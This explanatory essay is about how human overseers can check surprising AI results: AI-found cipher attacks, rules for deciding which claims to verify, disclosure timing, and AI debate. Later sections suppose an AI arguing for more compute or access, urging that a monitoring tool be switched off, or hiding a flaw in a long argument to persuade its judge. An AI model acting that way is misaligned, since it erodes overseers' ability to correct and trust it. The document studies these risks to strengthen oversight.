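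Acting on a conclusion needs more than confidence that it is true. Anthropic's constitution leaves Claude free to reach unusual conclusions but asks it to keep a very strong default toward conventional, expected behavior. If Claude disagrees with what people want it to do, it should normally raise the concern or decline to continue instead of acting alone. This is partly because Claude often can't see the wider situation or verify what people tell it. Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes, so if one copy accepts a false proof, thousands could act on it. The Model Spec similarly asks models to stay within the agreed scope, limit side effects, and ask before taking a step that may be hard to undo.

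In the zeta case, these limits made almost no difference. Launching reviewers, reading papers and drafting a write-up were all part of the task, and people decided when to publish. The limits would matter more if an AI system found a fast way to break a cipher that banks use. The system could test its program on keys that someone else had generated, and if the program recovered them, the system could reasonably believe that the attack worked. It should then give the program and the test results to the people it works for. It should not try the attack on a bank, post the code online or start replacing keys without permission. The test doesn't establish who should hear about the attack first or how long the banks need to replace the cipher.

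## What overseers should do with a surprising AI result

Checking an AI system's result can take longer than producing it. Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on seven-round AES in about a week, but two researchers at Anthropic needed nearly a month to trust it. They weren't cryptographers, and the company's researchers spent several hundred hours learning enough to validate the attack and write the paper. Nobody can check the attack by running it, because it needs far too much data.

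The model's attack on the signature scheme HAWK also cost roughly $100,000 in computing to find, but it comes with code that anyone can run. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that the attack recovered working signing keys for two public test keys in a few hours on one server. A later attack on LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, is just as easy to test on a randomly chosen key. It breaks a version with 13 of the cipher's 24 rounds in under an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic was confident in this attack before it knew why some keys are harder to recover than others.

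However, the HAWK test keys belonged to the smallest version, HAWK-256. For the two larger versions, Anthropic estimates that the work needed falls from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ operations and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸² (The Hacker News, 2026). Nobody can run attacks of that size, so an overseer who wants to rely on those figures has to study the analysis, as with AES.

### Deciding which claims to check

An overseer with more claims than time needs a rule for choosing among them. Let p be the chance that a claim is true, given the evidence supplied with it. Let D be the loss from dismissing it if it is true, A the loss from acting on it if it is false, and C the cost of a check that would settle it. Without a check, the overseer can expect to lose:

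- p × D by ignoring the claim
- (1 − p) × A by accepting it

The overseer would choose the smaller of the two, so the check is worth doing when C is less than both. The table applies this rule to four invented claims, with all losses and C in staff hours.

| Claim | Expected loss if ignored | Expected loss if accepted | Cost of check | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program recovers keys from a cipher the company uses | 30% × 10,000 = 3,000 | 70% × 2,000 = 1,400 | 2 | Check |
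| An 80-page argument concludes that another cipher in use is weak | 5% × 20,000 = 1,000 | 95% × 5,000 = 4,750 | 300 | Check |
| An 80-page argument slightly improves an attack that nobody can run | 20% × 50 = 10 | 80% × 100 = 80 | 300 | Set aside |
| A faster sorting routine passes its tests | 98% × 40 = 39 | 2% × 100 = 2 | 10 | Accept |

The second claim is probably false, but it deserves 300 hours of checking because ignoring it would cause such a large loss if it were true. The third doesn't deserve that much time, even though it is more likely to be true. An overseer can set it aside without calling it false, and better evidence could change the decision. If the producer supplied a formal proof whose statement took five hours to compare with the intended one, the check would become worthwhile. An overseer who can't check everything should start with the first claim, where two hours of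 work avoid an expected loss of 1,400.

The formula assumes that the check is perfect and immediate. If it lets some false claims through or delays a decision, C should include the expected losses from those errors or delays. Overseers should estimate p from track records and earlier checks, not from the model's own confidence, since GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's forecasts of its success were six times too high. When a mistake in either direction would be disastrous, one check may not be enough. If either mistake could lose 10 million hours, accepting a claim that is 99.9% likely to be true still carries an expected loss of 10,000 hours, which would justify a second check by a different method.

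### What to ask for

The producer of a result can often make it easier to check at little cost. Before spending much time on a result, an overseer should ask for:

- the exact claim, including the sizes or conditions it covers and the best earlier result
- a check that someone else can rerun, preferably on inputs the overseer chooses
- every assumption, including theorems from other papers and hypotheses inside a formal statement
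- failed attempts, with the reason each one failed and the effort spent on it
- the number of tries behind the success, counting parallel agents, restarts and abandoned targets
- the model's own objections, along with those of an instance that had instructions to refute the result

The model's objections are only a starting point, because the gap in the zeta argument involved the worry its author had ranked last.

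Overseers also need more than a mention of a formal proof in the summary. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of which came with some Lean code. Three papers without any have since been retracted because of a sign error. Xena argues that AI-written Lean code is an important signal but needs to be tested first, mainly because the statement proved in Lean may not match the one in the paper. As of November, Xena notes, nobody had systematically run those tests on OpenAI's release, so the three retractions are a minimum count of the flawed papers in it.

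### Why the number of tries matters

Suppose a check passes 1% of false claims. If a model tries once and passes, the likelihood ratio can be as high as 100. But if the model made 200 independent tries and reported only the one that passed, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, even when the claim is false. The likelihood ratio then can't exceed 1/0.87, or about 1.15, so the report provides almost no evidence for the claim. The overseer receives the same document in both cases and can't tell them apart without asking how many tries the model made.

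The number of tries matters much less when the check is strict. With a false-pass rate of one in a million, 200 tries have only a 0.02% chance of producing a false pass, and the likelihood ratio can still reach 5,000. For example, if a program recovers a key that someone else generated, the number of earlier programs that failed hardly matters.

An overseer can also correct for this with a fresh test. If the model selects its best candidate from 200 and the overseer tests that candidate once on an input the model has never seen, the false-pass rate for the new test is back to 1%. The new input could be a new random key for the LEA attack, or new data for a pattern in measurements. A written proof has no new input to try, so it needs a stricter check.

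Attempts are rarely fully independent. If all 200 repeat the same mistake, they tend to pass or fail together, so they count as fewer than 200 independent attempts. The calculation therefore gives the worst case, which is safer to assume when a developer can't say how similar the attempts were.

### How cryptographers judged the lattice findings

In November 2026, outside experts had to judge a new way to attack certain lattice problems with a quantum computer, which an internal Claude model had found. Two US encryption standards depend on problems of this type. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and most web browsers and servers already support it. ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Both are meant to replace older methods such as RSA, which a large quantum computer could break.

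Anthropic shared the results privately with several cryptographers on November 16 and published four papers on November 30. The Cryptography Incident Review Group published its verdict the same day. Otto (2026) had reported the group's formation only a day earlier, in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*. The group lists 21 members, including Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, who helped design both standards. He knows them unusually well but also has a reputation at stake, so it is important that other experts review the results too.

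CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) starts with the exact claim. The lattices consist of k components, each of size n, and the attack takes about n^(poly(k) × log n) steps, where poly(k) is a polynomial in k. If k is fixed and constants are ignored, the number of steps grows roughly like n^(log₂ n), from 2¹⁰⁰ for n = 1,024 to 2¹²¹ for n = 2,048. If the number of steps instead doubled every time n rose by 1, it would go from 2¹⁰²⁴ to 2²⁰⁴⁸. Increasing n therefore adds much less security than cryptographers had believed.

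But the two standards keep n at 256 and raise k for more security, and the new attack slows down sharply as k grows. The ignored factors are also enormous. CIRG used AI models to help optimize the attack and estimate how much computation it needs, and found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. Older attacks would need vastly less computation, and even those are far from feasible.

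Lean's acceptance of the proofs didn't establish what the theorem meant for real systems, which is the main subject of CIRG's assessment. The details of the result mattered for that question. Aaronson (2026), a quantum computing theorist, wrote *Now It Can Be Told* before the paper was out. Assuming the result was correct, he concluded that the problems behind the standards could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. After seeing the paper, he added that the computation required is also exponential in a polynomial of k, as Tsai (2026) quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*. Aaronson called this the most important new information, because the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether someone can improve that part of the attack.

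The official conclusions sound different but are compatible. Anthropic said the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices" without affecting today's security, according to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*. CIRG found that the attack falls far short of breaking the standards, expects someone to improve it soon, and doesn't know whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. On December 3, three days after publication, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. NIST was judging the current standards, while Anthropic's lower confidence was about the long term.

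CIRG's recommendations make sense whether or not the attack improves:

- Keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs.
- Use the highest security level that each application can support.
- Combine methods that rest on different mathematics. If one has a 5% chance of failing and the other a 2% chance, and the failures are independent, both fail only 0.1% of the time.
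- Design systems so that operators can replace one method quickly.
- Develop more standards based on other designs, even if they are less efficient.

Anthropic reported no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the special structure. CIRG considers the model's failure to find such attacks, together with some positive results in the papers, meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure. The strength of this evidence depends on how hard the model looked, so CIRG asks AI companies to share what they tried, which systems they failed to break, and how much effort they put into each one.

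### The cost of reacting too quickly

Believing the most dramatic version of the news could have led to harm. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, describes two weeks of rumors, including false claims that RSA was broken. An organization that heard that post-quantum encryption had failed might have stopped its transition and stayed with RSA, which is more vulnerable to quantum computers. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised organizations already using the new standards to do nothing for the moment. He thought a mistake during a rushed key change was more likely to expose their data than leaving the keys alone, and he expected experts to need weeks or months to work out the implications.

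Automatic disbelief also does harm, though the harm takes longer to appear. If cryptographers had dismissed the HAWK attack because an AI found it, NIST might have standardized a scheme with about half the key strength its designers intended. Dismissing the lattice result would have left organizations without a plan if someone later improved the attack.

Precautions that take little work reduce both risks while a check is under way. In the second row of the earlier table, the company faces a 5% chance of losing 20,000 hours. Suppose making the cipher easy to replace takes 200 hours and would cut that loss to 2,000. This saves 5% of 18,000 hours, or 900 hours on average, which is more than the 200 it takes, so the precaution is worth taking before anyone has read the 80-page argument.

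### Whom to tell, and when

Anthropic gave HAWK's designers the attack in June and announced it on the public NIST mailing list on July 28, the day it published the result. It also sent advance copies to the US government and industry partners. The delay put hardly anyone at risk because HAWK was still only a candidate, and it gave the designers time to look for a mistake. Another team had meanwhile used GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK by a different mathematical route, so a discoverer can't assume a result will stay private.

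The lattice results were harder to keep secret. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive, posted a cryptographic hash of the main paper's title, which would later prove he had known it. Michael DeBono then used Gemini and Claude Fable to guess titles until one produced the same hash. Adding a long random string to the title before hashing it would have prevented this. Aaronson couldn't see why Anthropic didn't release the paper once rumors began, since the attack posed no imminent threat. His view seems right for a result of this kind, because secrecy protected few people and left the false rumors about RSA unanswered.

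A result that does threaten systems in use needs different handling. On December 2, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography, but that these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat." Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't check the claim.

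There is some indirect evidence for the secret claim. Both companies are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. This expensive decision suggests they believe the findings, though they could be mistaken about how serious the weaknesses are. If the attacks can be run at a reduced size, an independent body could generate keys and ask the companies to recover them, which would test the attacks without revealing how they work. An organization can act without knowing whether the claim is true, because CIRG had already recommended the same transition for other reasons.

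### Proofs that people can't follow

Some proofs are hard to judge even for the person who posed the problem. In AI fails' *Even more on AI and math*, a theoretical computer scientist describes receiving an AI proof that settled a question they had first posted in 2015. When the researcher tried ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, it made only partial progress. After a colleague, Ryan O'Donnell, suggested that it first try to prove the problem NP-hard (at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast solution), the model succeeded on its first attempt, in nearly an hour.

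The proof ran to more than seven pages, and the researcher couldn't find the intuition behind it or keep all its notation in mind. The two colleagues had the model look for faults and test many examples, and it found nothing wrong. The researcher thought the proof was probably correct but decided it would be easier to write a new one. The new proof was two pages long and established a slightly stronger statement.

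The researcher already knew the answer and had tried to read the AI's argument, so this wasn't a blind re-derivation. But the new proof doesn't depend on the old one being right, and people can check it. Producing it took considerable time, even for someone with years of experience in the area. If a specialist needed even 20 hours for each of the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release, reading them all would take more than seven years of full-time work.

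An overseer can reduce the expert's work by first asking the AI for a shorter proof or a formal one. A formal proof can show that the theorem is true without helping anyone understand why. The missing explanation matters if people want to build on the method, but not if they need only the conclusion.

### Empirical claims and advice that suits the AI

A claim about the physical or social world can fail because of something that isn't in the data, such as the loose cable that made OPERA's neutrinos appear to travel faster than light. The overseer should therefore ask the system to predict the result of a new measurement, then have another group make that measurement with different equipment. If the claim recommends a change, such as a new way to schedule hospital staff, a trial on one ward tests the prediction while limiting the damage from a mistake.

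The number of tries is especially important. If an AI system examines 500 possible relationships and none of them is real, about 25 will pass a test with a 5% false-positive rate, and any of them could look convincing if reported alone.

Overseers should take extra care when the recommended action would give the AI system more computing power, wider access or less supervision. A system that benefits from a conclusion may argue for it whether or not it is true. Suppose a system is 90% likely to request more computing power when it needs it and 80% likely when it doesn't. The likelihood ratio of the request is only about 1.1, so the request is weak evidence of need. Training that rewards a system for finishing tasks could produce this behavior even if the system has no plans of its own.

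A surprising AI result may be right, so the overseer should separate the factual claim from the proposed action. For example, an AI system might report that 30% of a monitoring tool's alerts are false alarms and recommend turning the tool off. People can test the figure on a random sample of alerts that they draw themselves. If the figure is correct, they could repair the tool or change its threshold, and the other 70% of alerts are a strong reason to keep it running. Someone who doesn't rely on the system's output to meet a deadline should make the final decision.

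### Hidden flaws and debate

A capable AI system could also persuade an overseer with a long argument that contains one well-hidden mistake. *AI safety via debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to expose such mistakes. Two AI systems take opposite sides before a human judge, who may know much less than either of them. If an argument has 1,000 steps, for example, the system arguing against it names the faulty group of 100 steps, then the faulty group of ten within it, then the faulty step. The judge has to examine only that step. Examining 50 steps at random would give the judge a 5% chance of finding the mistake.

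This works only if the critic knows where the mistake is. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters could often construct arguments with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. Similarly, a quick test can show that a large number isn't prime without revealing any of its factors. If someone argues that the number is prime by listing a million ranges and asserting that none contains a factor, the critic knows that at least one assertion is false but not which one. The critic could show the judge the quick test in this case, but in many other cases the critic has only a well-founded suspicion. The judge can't accept "there is a mistake somewhere" as an answer, because a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument.

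Experiments have shown that debate can help with easier problems. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories they couldn't read, while two language models argued for different answers and quoted the text. The people answered 88% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% without any help. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that weaker models judged more accurately after a debate than after hearing one adviser who might be defending the wrong answer. But when the judge already had the same information as the debaters, debate wasn't consistently better than having the judge answer directly. In the story experiment, an honest debater could often expose an error by quoting a passage, so the results provide little evidence about errors that nobody can locate.

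In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial solution called prover-estimator debate. One model, the prover, divides its argument into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover must then challenge particular estimates as too high or too low. Roughly speaking, the estimator no longer has to find the mistake, because small doubts about many steps add up. If it gives each of 1,000 independent steps a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is only about 37%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, an honest debater can win without much more computation than a dishonest one.

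One condition is that the conclusion mustn't depend on very small changes in the probability that each step is correct. A sound 1,000-step proof fails this condition, because whether to believe it depends on whether that probability is 99.9% or 100%. A proof assistant can handle that case by checking every step. A long argument that a new power plant is safe may also fail, and nobody can fully formalize it, so the overseer should ask for several shorter arguments that don't share steps or data, and approve only reversible actions until those arguments hold up.
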